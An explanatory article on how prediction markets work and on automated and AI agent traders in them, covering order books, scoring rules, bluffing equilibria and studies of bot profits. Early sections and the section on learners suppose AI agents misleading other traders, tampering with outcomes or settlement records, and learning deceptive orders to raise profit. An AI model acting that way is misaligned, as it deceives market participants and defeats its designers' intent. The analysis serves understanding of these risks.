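# AI agents as traders in prediction markets, and what it does to honesty

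## How does a prediction market work, and what would honesty mean in one?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The contracts cover elections, wars, inflation figures and, above all, sport. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) traces the idea behind these markets to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices gather dispersed knowledge better than any central planner can. In 2007 a group of scholars that included Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman endorsed prediction markets as an aid to public and private decisions. The reasoning is that traders who know something others do not can profit by trading on it, and their trades move the price toward what they know.

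Hayek was thinking of people, but programs now do much of the trading. Some of the newer ones use language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can read the news, estimate a probability and place a bet without human help. Having money at stake might make these programs truthful, since they lose money when they are wrong. But they might also profit by misleading other traders, or by interfering with the event or with the record that settles the bet.

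### The contract and its price

A prediction market contract might pay $1 if US health authorities count at least 10,000 measles cases this year, and nothing otherwise. A trader who buys it at 30 cents gains 70 cents if the count reaches 10,000 and loses 30 cents if it does not. If the true probability is p, her average gain is p × $1 − $0.30, which is positive only when p exceeds 30%. She would gain an average of 10 cents per contract if p were 40% and lose an average of 10 cents if it were 20%. Fees raise the break-even point slightly. Someone who thinks the outbreak will stay small can buy a "no" contract at about 70 cents, which pays $1 if the count falls short of 10,000.

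People usually read prediction market prices as probabilities. In Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*, for example, a "yes" contract at 40 cents stands for a 40% chance. This convention holds only roughly, because a price also reflects who has money to bet and how much they enjoy long shots. Betting also rewards true belief only under certain conditions.

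### Order books and thin markets

The largest platforms match traders through an order book, a running list of the prices at which people are offering to buy or sell. For the measles contract it might look like this:

| Price | "Yes" contracts for sale | "Yes" contracts wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 38¢ | 1,000 | |
| 33¢ | 500 | |
| 31¢ | 200 | |
| 29¢ | | 300 |
| 27¢ | | 400 |

Analysts usually take the midpoint between the best bid (29 cents) and the best offer (31 cents) as the market's probability, here 30%.

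A trader can post an order or take one. To post, the trader adds an order to the list, such as a bid for 100 contracts at 30 cents, and waits. That price is better than the 31 cents sellers are asking, but the bid may never be accepted, or it may be accepted only because news has just made the contracts worth less than 30 cents. To take, the trader accepts an order already on the list, paying 31 cents and owning the contracts at once. Market makers post bids and offers at the same time and hope to earn the difference between the two prices.

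Now suppose a trader wants 700 contracts immediately. The first 200 cost 31 cents each and the next 500 cost 33 cents each, for a total of $227. The cheapest remaining offer is then 38 cents, and the midpoint rises to 33.5 cents. The purchase has raised the published probability by 3.5 percentage points, whether or not the trader knows anything about measles.

Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb orders without such jumps. A thin market has so few orders or traders that a small trade moves the price a lot. Markets on real health questions have been thin. When the exchange Kalshi opened in July 2021, it listed weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations. These averaged $8,000 of trading each, too little to be credible according to the Asterisk essay. One question was whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the week ending 28 December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the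 Omicron variant hit, and the answer was yes.

Markets with more money in them are not reliably more accurate. The same essay compared markets on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket and found that heavier trading went with greater accuracy in markets that ran for 90 days or more, roughly a quarter of the sample, but found no statistically significant link in shorter ones. Its author suspects that entertaining questions attract bets from uninformed traders, or that high volume sometimes comes from a few people wagering thousands of dollars each. He runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has some financial interest in finding fault with prediction markets.

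### Who decides what happened

When the event is over, the platform resolves the contract by declaring "yes" or "no" and paying out. It bases this decision on a resolution source, which can be a sensor, price feed, report or person. A measles contract would pay according to the official count, even though that may differ from the number of people who caught the disease.

A market's question can differ widely from the measure that settles it. Kalshi runs weekly markets on which AI model is best, and settles them by Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. According to Asterisk, AI experts do not regard Arena as a credible measure of quality. A trader who knows very well which model is most capable could still lose money there, because traders have to predict how users will vote.

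A contract's wording can also cause trouble. After Israeli airstrikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026, Kalshi froze $54 million of trades on whether he would be "out as Supreme Leader" by given dates, saying it does not allow contracts tied directly to death. The company conceded that its wording was ambiguous and reimbursed users about $2.2 million. Under its revised terms, if a key figure's death affects a contract, the contract settles at the odds from before the death, so it can pay an amount between $0 and $1.

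### The platforms and their size

Polymarket, which Shayne Coplan founded in 2020, runs on cryptocurrency. It records each trade on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, under the number of the "wallet" that made it. Most trading takes place on an international site that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, does not oversee, though the CFTC does regulate a smaller US arm. Because the ledger is public, researchers can study how individual wallets trade. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* tracked 11,989 active wallets over six weeks in May and June 2026. The median wallet made 46 trades and the average trade was worth $6.50, but 11% of wallets made a thousand trades or more. The sample came from ten high-volume events, so it leans toward popular questions. One person may also run several wallets,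 and the ledger doesn't show whether a wallet's owner is a human or a program, so researchers have to infer that from the wallet's behaviour.

Kalshi, a US exchange regulated by the CFTC, releases no comparable data on its users. On Manifold, a third site, people trade with play money and write their own questions, so a developer can test an automated forecaster there without risking cash.

The size of the real-money platforms depends on what one counts. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) cites a count by the venture firm a16z crypto that puts trading across prediction markets at a record $123.6 billion in October 2026. That notional figure values every contract at the $1 it might pay, so a measles contract bought at 30 cents adds a full dollar. Traders paid $22.7 billion, about 18 cents per contract.

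Parlays, which pay only if several things all happen, widen the gap between volume and money staked. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on a record Saturday in September, long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's $3.01 billion volume. Bettors staked $4.1 million on them, or roughly a third of a cent for each dollar of potential payout. In the third quarter, parlays supplied about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion volume, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). Growth figures need the same caution. Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, and sport made up most of the increase, according to *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026).

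Sport dominates trading on prediction markets. Pew Research Center found that it made up 80% of Kalshi's volume and 39% of Polymarket's between July 2024 and the spring of 2026, and Polymarket has since shifted further towards sport. *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026), by the data vendor TickFoundry, tallies the site's blockchain trades at the prices paid. It puts volume at $86.6 million a day in the 30 days to 2 November 2026, with 71% on sports and video-game contests and 3.4% on the US midterm elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, the equivalent share for election markets was 77%.

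The headline totals, in the billions, are therefore a poor guide to how liquid any particular question is. Asterisk's author started with about 194,000 markets on the two platforms and judged 6,797 of them potentially useful to anyone other than a bettor. Among the recent ones, the average volume was about $1 million but the median was $42,000, because a handful of famous questions took most of the money. A typical market on tariffs or disease is much closer in liquidity to the thin order book above than to a market on a football final.

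### Scoring a forecast

Profit is one way to grade a forecaster, but researchers more often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Kalshi's 3% forecast on German COVID cases scores 0.94, close to the worst possible score of 1. Events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen, so one bad score is weak evidence of a bad forecaster, and researchers average scores over many questions.

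A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, provided the report cannot affect the event. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25.

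Accurate forecasts are not always profitable. A program that assigns a 95% probability to events already trading at 95 cents will have a good Brier score but earn nothing.

### Bots, learners and agents

A bot is any program that trades automatically, most often by fixed rules. A simple one can trade without forecasting the event. If "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 49 cents on the same question, it buys both for 97 cents and collects $1 whatever happens.

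Other programs learn to trade through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward. In a market, the reward is usually profit. The designer chooses the reward, and the program develops its tactics during training. If placing misleading orders increases profit, the program may learn to place them even though nobody told it to.

Here, an AI agent mainly means a system built on a language model that gathers information, forms a view and places trades by itself. FutureSearch entered AI forecasters in a play-money market in January 2024, using GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, which are weak models by current standards. Its founder reports in Asterisk that the forecasters outperformed most human traders. Such an agent can also explain a trade, post a comment or message another agent, so it can make false statements in the ordinary sense, which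 the 97-cent bot cannot. The categories overlap, since developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and an agent can write and run a rule-based bot.

### Three kinds of honesty

A trader in such a market can be honest in at least three senses. It can trade on its true beliefs, buying when the contract's price is below the probability it assigns to the event and selling when the price is above it. It can make true statements. It can also avoid tampering with the outcome or the record of that outcome.

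A trader can easily be honest in one of these ways and not the other. Imagine a trader who thinks the measles contract has a 50% chance of paying and buys at 30 cents. Her trade is honest because it matches her belief, but she then lies by writing on a forum that the outbreak is fading, hoping frightened holders will sell to her cheaply. The man who bought 700 contracts for $227 might have done the reverse. If he privately put the chance at 20% and wanted only to create the appearance of a surge, he said nothing false but traded against his belief. That is price manipulation, which means trading to move a price away from what the evidence supports.

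Worse conduct can pass the first test. A trader who buys "yes" and bribes a clerk to pad the case count sincerely believes that the contract will pay, and is right. This is settlement manipulation, which means changing the record that decides the bet. Outcome manipulation means changing the event itself, as when a footballer misses a penalty on purpose. Rewarding traders for matching their beliefs to the outcome doesn't protect against this, because they can also make the two match by altering the outcome.

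Some behaviour that looks dishonest is harmless. A hospital that expects few measles cases might still pay 35 cents for "yes" contracts as insurance against a bad year. It is trading above its own estimate to cover a risk, not to mislead anyone. A trader who has done good research and keeps it quiet while buying is not lying either, and the theory of these markets assumes that traders behave this way. Insider trading can pass all three tests, since the insider may trade on a true belief, say nothing and not interfere with the outcome. It is wrong because it misuses confidential information.

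It is hard to say what a program's "true belief" is. With a language-model agent, a researcher can ask for a probability when the answer has no consequences for the agent, or read the estimate it writes in its private reasoning, and then compare that number with its orders and public statements. This comparison is useful but imperfect, because the written estimate may not match the computation that produced the trade. It can't be made for the 97-cent bot, which produces no such estimate.

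## When does a market reward a trader for acting on its true belief?

Economists have proved theorems about only one of the three kinds of honesty, trading on one's true belief. The proofs do not start from order books like those of Kalshi and Polymarket, where an informed trader can have reasons to hide what she knows. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues point out in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010) that someone who alone holds a piece of information earns more by leaking it into the price gradually than by revealing it at once. If every trader were rational and traded only for profit, there might be no trading, because buyers would take any offer to sell a contract as a sign that it is probably overpriced.

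The best theoretical case for honest trading comes from the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson describes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). Under this design, a sponsor pays for a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. Vendors have used rules from the same family to run internal markets for Ford and General Electric, according to Ostrovsky's *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012). Begin, Gho and colleagues used the LMSR to run markets among language models in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026).

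### How the market maker sets its price

Let Y and N be the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders have bought so far. The market maker keeps track of a single quantity, the cost function:

C(Y, N) = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and b is a number that the sponsor chooses. A trader who buys contracts pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of a "yes" contract is the slope of C, meaning the cost per contract of buying a very small amount:

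price of "yes" = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The "yes" and "no" prices always add up to $1, and both start at 50 cents. A larger b makes the market more liquid, since traders must buy more contracts to move the price by the same amount.

Suppose b is 100, the price is 50 cents and a trader believes the event has a 70% chance of happening. If she buys 84.7 "yes" contracts, C rises from 69.3 to 120.4, so she pays $51.1, and the price rises to 70 cents. She makes $33.6 if the event happens and loses $51.1 if it does not. By her estimate, her average profit is 0.7 × $33.6 − 0.3 × $51.1, or $8.2. The table compares this with buying fewer or more contracts.

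| Price she moves to | Contracts bought | Cost | Profit if "yes" | Loss if "no" | Average profit at a 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60¢ | 40.5 | $22.3 | $18.2 | $22.3 | $6.1 |
| 70¢ | 84.7 | $51.1 | $33.6 | $51.1 | $8.2 |
| 80¢ | 138.6 | $91.6 | $47.0 | $91.6 | $5.4 |
| 90¢ | 219.7 | $160.9 | $58.8 | $160.9 | −$7.1 |

Each contract is worth 70 cents to her on average. The first costs about 50 cents, and each one after it costs slightly more. She profits on average only from contracts that cost less than 70 cents, so she should stop buying when the price reaches her belief. If she keeps buying until the price reaches 90 cents, her losses on the later contracts outweigh her gains on the earlier ones.

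The same holds for any starting price and any belief. A trader who moves the price from s to r makes b × ln(r/s) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − s)) if it does not. If she believes the probability is q, her average profit changes with r at the rate b × (q − r) / (r × (1 − r)). This rate is positive when r is below q and negative when r is above q, so her average profit is highest at r = q.

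Hanson describes the rule as a chain of forecasts. Each trader replaces the last forecast with her own, pays the previous forecaster's score and collects the score for the new one. She cannot change the earlier forecast, so she can increase her profit only by improving her own. The intermediate payments cancel out, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last. With two outcomes and a starting price of 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.3 in this example, however many people trade.

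The rule rewards a trader for acting on her belief, but it can't make the belief correct. If the event's true probability is 40%, the trader who buys until the price reaches 70 cents loses $17.2 on average, even though she made the best trade available given her belief.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds for someone who trades only once, gains nothing outside the market from its price, cannot influence the event, has enough money to move the price to the level she chooses, and does not mind risk.

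It does fairly little harm if either of the last two conditions fails, because the price still moves towards the trader's belief, though it stops short. A trader with only $20 to spend would run out of money when the price reached 59 cents. A cautious trader might stop at 60 cents even if she could afford more, because continuing to 70 cents adds $2.1 to her average profit but $28.8 to her possible loss.

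Even when nobody can influence the event, a trader who expects to trade again, or who has money elsewhere that depends on the price, may do best by trading against her own belief. Influence over the event is a more serious problem. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies traders who have such influence. A forecast can also change an event simply because people read it.

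### Traders who can come back

A trader who expects to trade again has to consider what others will learn from her first trade. She might withhold her information until later, or bluff by betting against it so that others make mistakes she can exploit. Chen and colleagues analyse a simple case in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Whether Alice should be honest depends on how her information relates to Bob's.

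In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each see the result of a different coin flip, and a contract pays $1 if both coins land heads. With fair coins, the price starts at 25 cents. Let b again be 100. If each of them could trade only once, Alice would earn an average of $21.6 by going first and $34.7 by going second. She earns more by waiting because Bob's information makes hers more valuable: once his trade has shown that his coin landed heads, her coin determines whether the contract pays.

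Bluffing is riskier. Suppose Alice's coin lands tails, so she knows the contract is worthless. She could trade honestly, pushing the price down to almost zero, and make a certain $28.80. Or she could bluff by buying until the price reaches 50 cents, as she would if she had seen heads, and lose $40.50 on those purchases. If Bob saw heads and trusts her, he will then push the price close to $1, and she can bet against the contract at a very large profit.

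Bob knows that Alice might bluff, so he does not fully trust her. If he has heads, he raises the price only to 75 cents, and Alice makes $138.6 by pushing it back down to zero. If he has tails, he pushes the price to zero, and Alice is left with her loss from the bluff. Bob has heads half the time, so bluffing earns Alice $28.8 on average, exactly what she would earn by trading honestly.

That balance makes bluffing part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Bob would trust Alice if she never bluffed, which would make a bluff very profitable, but if she always bluffed, he would learn nothing from her purchases and her bluffs would fail. Chen and colleagues show that when her first trade must be either the honest one or the one she would honestly make on heads, in equilibrium she bluffs on tails one time in three. The market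 therefore shows a 75% chance of an event that Alice knows to be impossible in one of every twelve rounds.

Other kinds of information make bluffing a mistake. Suppose traders bet on whether a factory used good or poor materials in a batch of products, and each trader is a customer who owns one. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials were good and a 10% chance if they were poor. The customers' observations are all evidence about the same materials, so they partly duplicate each other. A customer who waits to trade lets someone else profit from the information they have in common.

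A simpler version shows how much a trader can lose by waiting. Two inspectors examine the batch separately, and each reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. If the price starts at 50 cents and b is 100, the inspector who trades first earns $19.3 on average and the one who trades second earns $12.6. Chen and colleagues prove that when traders' information is independent once the true answer is fixed, as it is here, the only equilibrium is for all traders to move the price to their beliefs at the first opportunity. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) restates the result in terms of substitutes, showing that honest trading is an equilibrium when one trader's information partly replaces the other's.

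Many real questions mix the two cases. Two traders who follow the same national measles reports have overlapping information and should trade quickly. Two county officials who each know only their own county's count are closer to the coin-flippers, since neither count replaces the other and the total depends on both. The theory has some experimental support. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, cites an experiment by Jian and Sami in which people behaved strategically, as the theory predicts, when the experimenters fixed the order of trading.

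Bluffing is harder to rule out when nobody knows which trade will be the last. Dimitrov and Sami, whose earlier work forms part of *Gaming Prediction Markets*, showed that when traders have independent information, like the coin flips, no equilibrium reveals all of it after a finite number of trades. If one did, the next-to-last trader would do better to bluff, let the last trader reveal his information, and then trade again. They propose shrinking gains and losses by a constant factor each round, so that traders earn less by waiting. Traders may still bluff under this rule, but the gap between the price and the forecast based on all their information shrinks exponentially.

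### Gains outside the market

A trader may also care about the price for reasons unrelated to her bets. Slightly misstating her belief costs little under the LMSR, because the profit curve is nearly flat around its peak. The trader who believes the probability is 70% gives up only 64 cents on average if she moves the price to 75 cents instead of 70. If she is the last to trade and someone pays her 20 cents for every percentage point on the final price, she does best by pushing it to about 74 cents.

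Chen, Gao and colleagues use the example of a health agency that runs a prediction market on the severity of the coming flu season and orders vaccine according to the final price. A vaccine manufacturer trades first and other traders follow. The manufacturer can make money in the market by revealing what it knows, but it can sell more vaccine if the forecast is high.

Suppose the company's private evidence puts the chance of a severe season at either 30% or 70%. If the estimate is 30%, moving the price to 70 cents instead of 30 cents costs the company $33.90 on average with b at 100. If the company expects more than that in extra vaccine profits from being believed, honest trading cannot be an equilibrium. The sponsor can raise the cost of lying by raising b, but this also increases the sponsor's own possible loss. With b at one million, the same misstatement costs the company about $339,000,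 though a national vaccine order could still be worth more, and the sponsor could lose up to $693,000 in a market that starts at 50 cents.

The other traders can see the company's motive and will discount its trades. This hurts the company when its evidence does point to a severe season, so it may exaggerate to be believed. Suppose being believed is worth $58 to the company whatever its evidence. If its evidence puts the chance of a severe season at 30%, it would lose $58.30 by moving the price to 80 cents, slightly more than it could gain. If its evidence puts the chance at 70%, it would lose only $2.80. When the price goes to 80 cents, the other traders can therefore infer that the evidence is strong and set the price accordingly, so they aren't misled even though the company has traded above its own belief.

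This costly signal fails if a company with weak evidence has sufficiently more to gain from being believed than a company with strong evidence. Even where the signal can work, Chen, Gao and colleagues find other equilibria in which the company makes the same trade whatever it knows, so some of its information never reaches the price. If the other traders are unsure whether the company has an outside interest, and the possible interest is large enough, no equilibrium reveals all of the company's information. That last result is a problem for a market like Polymarket, where traders may be identifiable only by a wallet number.

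A trader's outside interest may be a bet in another market. Dimitrov and Sami studied two markets on related events, where Alice trades in the first, Bob then trades in the second, and Alice trades in the second after him. She can take a loss in the first market to mislead Bob, then recover the money by correcting his mistake in the second.

A trader can want an event to happen without wanting its price to rise. A drug company earns more in a bad flu season whatever the market price. If it doesn't mind risk and cannot affect the season, those earnings give it no reason to distort its trades. A company that does mind risk may trade as insurance, like the hospital that overpaid for measles contracts. The incentive to mislead comes from decisions that other people base on the price.

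### Why the price can still end up right

Bluffing makes a price misleading for a while, but it need not distort the final price. Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that, as a market nears its close, the price approaches the value implied by all the traders' combined information for a large class of contracts, which he calls separable. This happens in every equilibrium, even if traders withhold information or bluff, and whether or not their pieces of information are independent. The result covers markets that use scoring rules like the LMSR and a model in which informed traders trade alongside people who buy and sell at random.

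A contract is separable if its traders cannot all be stuck at a wrong price. More exactly, no set of starting beliefs can lead every trader, whatever she privately knows, to expect the same value for the contract while its actual value may be different. A contract that pays $1 if two fair coins match is not separable. If Alice sees only one coin and Bob sees only the other, each still thinks there is a 50% chance of a match. At 50 cents neither has a reason to trade, although together they know whether the coins match.

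The contract on two heads passes the test, because someone who sees tails knows that it is worthless. Alice bluffs on this same contract, so a market can encourage bluffing and still reach the right price in the end. The measles contract also passes if each trader knows the number of cases in her own region. The contract then depends on whether the sum of those numbers reaches 10,000, and Ostrovsky shows that contracts whose value rises with a sum of the traders' information are separable.

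His proof uses a hypothetical outside observer who sees every trade and knows the traders' strategies. Her beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while she was still unsure what the contract was worth, separability implies that at least one trader would have information that made the price look wrong, and could make a profit that did not dwindle as the close approached. Passing up that profit would not be the trader's best strategy, so this cannot happen in equilibrium.

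The theorem gives little information about how quickly the price approaches the truth. In the main model, traders have infinitely many rounds before the close. Ostrovsky shows that with a single informed trader and a finite number of rounds, the final price gets arbitrarily close to the truth if there are enough rounds. With several informed traders he needs a further condition, and he leaves open whether it is necessary. The price halfway through trading may therefore be badly wrong even when the theorem applies.

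The theorem also assumes capable traders who share the same starting beliefs and agree on how to interpret evidence. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable contracts can fail to gather information when some traders have only vague probabilities and dislike that vagueness. The opening price can then affect how much information the market gathers, which their experiment with prediction markets confirmed. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) begins to test whether AI agents reason well enough for the theorem to apply.

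*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) shows that small changes in what traders privately know can destroy separability. It also finds that if traders can buy information cheaply enough, nearly every contract ends at the right price, whatever the traders knew at the start. In the matching-coins market, Alice could pay to see Bob's coin and would then have a reason to trade.

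Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that traders care only about their trading profits, so it does not cover the vaccine manufacturer. If several traders know that the flu season will be mild, any of them can profit by correcting an inflated price. But when only the manufacturer knows, no one else can make the correction, and the manufacturer gains from leaving the price wrong.

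## How much of the trading is done by machines, and what do they do?

The theorems about honest trading concern people who have beliefs about an event. Programs run many of the busiest accounts on prediction markets, and these programs can make money without such beliefs. The public ledger doesn't show which accounts are run by programs, so researchers' counts depend largely on the rule they use to identify them.

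### Counting the machines

The best-known count is *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino, April 2026), a Bloomberg analysis of about two million Polymarket wallets active since the start of 2025. It classifies wallets only by their number of trades, using a rule devised by Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* gives the resulting shares of wallets and volume. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the data vendor Bitquery, applies a stricter test, based on the hours when a wallet trades, to trades from September 2025 to August 2026. For Kalshi, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) groups accounts by how often they traded in the month before the 2024 US elections.

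| Count | Accounts singled out | Share of accounts | Share of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverman and colleagues, Polymarket | Averaged at least 50 trades per active day, or made 1,000 in all | 5% | 75% of volume |
| Bitquery, Polymarket | Placed orders in every hour of at least one day, typically under a minute apart | 0.5% | 28% of money, 63% of trades |
| Crane and Strumpf, Kalshi elections | Made more than 5,000 trades | 0.2% | 78.7% of volume |

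Della Vedova's rule probably counts some people as bots. Over the 16 months Bloomberg covered, a wallet could reach 1,000 trades by making about two a day. The rule would also count as bots the 11% of wallets in the Pew Research Center sample that made 1,000 trades in six weeks, although a determined sports bettor could make 25 trades a day by hand.

Bitquery's test has the opposite fault. It counts a program that trades slowly or shuts down overnight as a person, though it is unlikely to count a person as a machine, since no one places orders by hand every minute around the clock. When Bitquery timed when orders were filled instead of when wallets acted, the machines' share of the money rose from 28% to 44%. Some of the added wallets may belong to people, since a large order can go on filling while its owner sleeps. Under the stricter test, based on when wallets acted, the machines' share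 grew from about 16% of the money in September 2025 to about 29% in July 2026.

The Kalshi figure measures how concentrated trading was, and its link to automation is a guess. An account with 5,000 trades in 33 days averaged about 150 a day, and Crane and Strumpf say only that such a user is watching the market continuously or trading by algorithm. Concentration can arise without bots. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1% of Polymarket wallets account for 79.2% of the money traded. But only three of the 100 wallets that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded on the most events, where one would expect to find programs.

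Wash trading makes all the volume figures less reliable. Accounts trade back and forth with each other to create the appearance of activity, sometimes in the hope of earning cryptocurrency rewards. Columbia researchers estimated that it made up around 60% of Polymarket's trading in December 2024, 5% in May 2025 and 20% in early October 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

The share of trading done by machines also varies widely between markets. Polymarket offers contracts on whether bitcoin or another cryptocurrency will rise in the next five or 15 minutes. Armani (2026), in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, counted an address as a bot if it had accepted at least 1,000 offers on ten or more days in a month. These bots made 62% of the volume in 15-minute contracts and 55% in five-minute ones, but 31% in contracts lasting four hours to a week. Bitquery found a similar pattern across the whole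 site, with machines supplying 55% of the money traded in a market's last 15 minutes and 16% of the money traded more than a week before the end. A contract on this year's measles cases would therefore attract far less automated trading than the site's totals suggest.

### What the machines earn from

A program can earn money as a market maker. In the measles order book, it might buy 100 contracts at 29 cents and sell them at 31 cents, making $2 whatever happens to the case count. Out-of-date orders lose money when news arrives, so this work suits software that monitors the market constantly. Polymarket also pays market makers 20–25% of the revenue from fees it began charging in January 2026 to traders who accept their posted orders, according to Armani.

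Arbitrage means profiting from prices that contradict each other. The bot that buys "yes" and "no" for 97 cents does this within one market, but programs can also do it across two. Suppose "Team A wins" costs 35 cents while "Team A wins by at least two goals" costs 42 cents. The second event can't be more likely than the first, so a program buys "yes" on the first for 35 cents and "no" on the second for 58 cents. If the team wins by one goal, both contracts pay. Otherwise exactly one pays, so the program collects at least $1 for its 93 cents.

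In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) searched for both kinds on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025, using language models to find markets whose questions were logically linked. They estimate that traders made $40 million from arbitrage that year. According to DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to 'bot-like' bettors*, the three most successful wallets made $4.2 million from about 10,200 bets, and the researchers thought the largest players behaved like bots because they bet so often. Most opportunities yielded 1–5%. The profit is not certain, because the two purchases do not happen at the same instant, and if the second fails, the trader is left with an ordinary bet.

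Speed is a third source of income, especially in the short cryptocurrency contracts. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes a bot that watched prices on large cryptocurrency exchanges and bought on Polymarket whenever the odds there lagged behind. If bitcoin has just jumped and "up" still costs 50 cents, the contract is underpriced until the odds adjust. This bot does use information about the outcome, but it is public and perhaps a few seconds old.

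Such gaps can close quickly. *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots* (Jeff, 2026), an analysis from the investment firm IOSG Ventures, follows a wallet that turned $313 into $437,600 in January 2026, winning 98% of its bets. Its cumulative win rate later fell to 54.7%. Jeff attributes the fall to the new trading fee, which is doubtful because a fee reduces what a winning bet earns without affecting whether it wins. Competing bots may have taken the easy bargains, or the owner may have changed strategy.

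Some programs also appear to copy better-informed traders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* looked at long-shot bets on major military events. Wallets whose bets resembled those of insiders consistently moved first, and large bettors and bots followed. The early wallets earned the highest returns, but the followers had more money to bet and took most of the total profit. A bot in these markets may be profiting from someone else's real knowledge of the event.

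### Profit without foresight

Della Vedova tried to measure how much of traders' profit comes from forecasting. His study, summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, splits the returns on 222 million trades into a part from picking the winning side and a part from getting a good price. Automated traders earned $133 million although they picked the winner only 49.9% of the time, while ordinary traders picked it 51.3% of the time and lost money.

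A trader can win most of her bets and still lose money. If she buys only contracts that cost 85 cents, she should win about 85% of the time, and she will lose money if she wins 80%. Casual traders entered about three days before a market resolved, when the price already reflected much of the news, while bots entered more than eight days before. About 70% of the bots' advantage came from this timing, and the rest came from posting orders and other ways of getting better prices.

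The coin-flip figure is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. The 97-cent bot always buys both sides, so it wins exactly half its bets and still makes money every time. A skilled forecaster who bought 10-cent contracts that paid off 20% of the time would lose four bets in five but double her money on average. Della Vedova provides stronger evidence by comparing each group's success with the odds. Traders with foresight should pick winners more often than prices imply, and he found that no type of trader did.

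Quantpedia concludes that the bots behaved more like market makers than like people betting on an outcome. Their timing leaves some room for doubt, since an informed trader would also buy at 50 cents before the price climbs to 85. A few bots may well be good forecasters whose results are hidden by the average.

Bloomberg's figure of $131 million in bot profits is close to Della Vedova's but doesn't independently confirm it, because both come from applying his rule to the same public ledger. Silverman and colleagues also report that most bots lost money, and that the gains went mainly to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each. In 0xinsider's *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans*, 66% of the bots made a profit, but the sample can't be typical. Its bots made $114 million and its humans made $129 million. One trader's gain is another's loss in this market, so both groups can profit overall only if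 the sample leaves out many of the losers.

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion, supports the emphasis on prices. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Successful traders tended to post orders and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices on offer. The successful traders' orders also turned out well when the events resolved, perhaps because these traders had some forecasting skill or because impatient traders had accepted poor prices. Traders who did well one month were only modestly more likely to do well the next, and Akey, Grégoire and colleagues doubt that inside information explains the biggest winners' success.

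The Kalshi data are harder to interpret. Accounts with more than 5,000 trades earned 1.5% on the money they traded, after fees, while people who traded once lost 55.9%. The heaviest traders put 64% of their money in the main presidential contracts on Donald Trump, who won. They may have seen something that casual traders missed, or they may have been lucky, and one election is too little evidence to tell which. Crane and Strumpf also found that among accounts with more than 100 trades, four-fifths of the volume came from traders who held both sides of a contract, and that these traders paid prices that proved fair on average.

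Bitquery found that machines lost about $473,000 before fees and $2.8 million after fees in markets that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026. About 34% of machine-run wallets made a profit, compared with 38% of other wallets. These markets lasted nine days at most, which left little time for the early buying that Della Vedova found so profitable. That may partly explain why the two findings differ.

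So successful bots earn most of their money by posting prices, noticing inconsistencies and reacting quickly. These services help forecasting somewhat, because arbitrage brings related prices into line and posted orders make it cheaper for informed people to trade. But a wallet's profit is a poor guide to how well its owner predicts events. A developer who trains a program to maximise profit may end up with a faster market maker whose trades need not reflect any belief about the event.

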